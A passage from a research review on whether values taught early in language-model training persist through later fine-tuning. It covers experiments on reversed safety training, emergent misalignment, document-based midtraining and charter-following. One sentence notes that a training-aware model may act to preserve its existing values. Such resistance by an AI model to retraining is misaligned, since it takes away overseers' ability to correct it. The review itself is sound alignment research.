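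The most direct challenge to elasticity is that safety training can leave effects that remain after it is reversed. Huang, Chen and Dong trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their safety scores were back at the starting level, and then measured how well the models predicted the original safe answers. For Gemma-2-2B, the typical probability of a token in those answers was about 25% before any safety training and still about 35% after 1,024 steps of safety training and the reversal.

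This trace made the same values quicker to relearn, and the effect was larger after longer initial training. Early values therefore had a lasting effect, but the experiment doesn't show that they make different values harder to learn. Separately, a model that is aware of its training may act to preserve its existing values.

### Switching a model back and forth

If early values restricted later ones, switching a model repeatedly between good and bad behaviour should become harder. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. They wrote a safe answer to match each risky one for 6,000 financial questions. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and also repeated the process starting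 with the safe answers.

To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the model eight harmless questions unrelated to the training, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. The first round of training on risky answers sharply increased the rate of misaligned responses. Training on about 40 safe examples then brought the rate back down, and it stayed low when the model trained on the risky answers again. These few safe examples seemed to have protected the model against learning the bad values a second time.

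The apparent protection came mostly from a difference in answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model again. These results come from one model, and the eight questions are a narrow test of its values, but experimenters need to match the length and style of good and bad examples before concluding that a value is hard to change.

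### Values taught through documents

Documents that describe a value might affect a model more deeply than conversations that demonstrate it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared the two using compassion for animals, which ordinary safety training largely ignores. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals.

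The test has 26 questions about situations that affect animals, and a language model grades the answers on points such as whether they consider harm to animals and suggest practical ways to reduce it.

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Taught by documents | Taught by questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

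Training on documents had a much larger effect at first, but later training on 2,500 unrelated examples removed most of the advantage, and 5,000 removed nearly all of it. The comparison also favours documents, because the copy of the model trained on them received 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the other copy's 0.19 million. That much extra text might have been expected to make the effect last longer.

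Both copies scored higher after 5,000 examples that had nothing to do with animals than after 2,500. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found elsewhere that ordinary instruction training alone raises scores on this test, probably because the model gets better at answering questions. The final scores of about 52% therefore don't show how much of the original value remained in either copy.

One effect of the documents lasted longer. They never mentioned people, but models trained on them also became more compassionate towards humans. After instruction training, these models were still more compassionate towards humans than a control trained on documents about urban density.

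The rapid fading contrasts with the persistence that Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, since they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. That can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a base model in another experiment, and SFT still greatly reduced its compassion. The amount of text may matter more. Even the smaller document sets in the Tice experiments had about 500 million tokens, roughly 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

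Training on more text doesn't guarantee that values will last either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports midtraining a model on the Tice documents about badly behaved AI. The model behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

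### When the later data leaves a choice open

Early values matter most when later examples fit more than one value. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned them identically. In one case, the fine-tuning taught both models the same preferences among cheeses. The model trained on documents favouring affordable products learned to prefer affordable things in general, while the one trained on documents favouring American products learned to prefer American things. The early documents determined which broader value each model learned from the cheese preferences, but did not prevent either from learning the preferences themselves.

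In one version of the shipping experiments by Baines and colleagues, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. A model of about 110 billion parameters that had been trained on documents about the whole charter followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control that had not. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two rules without giving examples of anyone following them.

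The training method also affected the outcome. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned another model on examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. After SFT, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control when the two conflicted. After RL on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. This may be because trial and error finds that simple rule more easily than a charter with several conditions. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that RL for general helpfulness did not reduce compassion for animals, while SFT did. RL doesn't consistently preserve earlier values, and its effect may depend on whether the reward gives the model an easier alternative.

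These experiments suggest that early values last best when later training gives the model chances to act on them, or uses a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Later training unrelated to the values has mixed effects. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on Python kept their dispositions, but compassion for animals faded during ordinary instruction training, and refusals often weaken during reasoning training. Even a few examples that directly contradict an early value can displace it quickly.

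Baines and colleagues found that the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of midtraining, which they varied up to a billion tokens. They used only a few model families and mostly trained each version once. Their charter was also fictional, so nothing else in the models' training text supported it. A value that appears throughout ordinary text may be harder to displace, and their reverse test gives some sign of this. Models that had read about maximising profit chose it 92% of the time, and replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the charter lowered this to 46%. The same share of contrary examples reduced charter-following much more. The profit motive may have persisted more because it was already familiar from pretraining.
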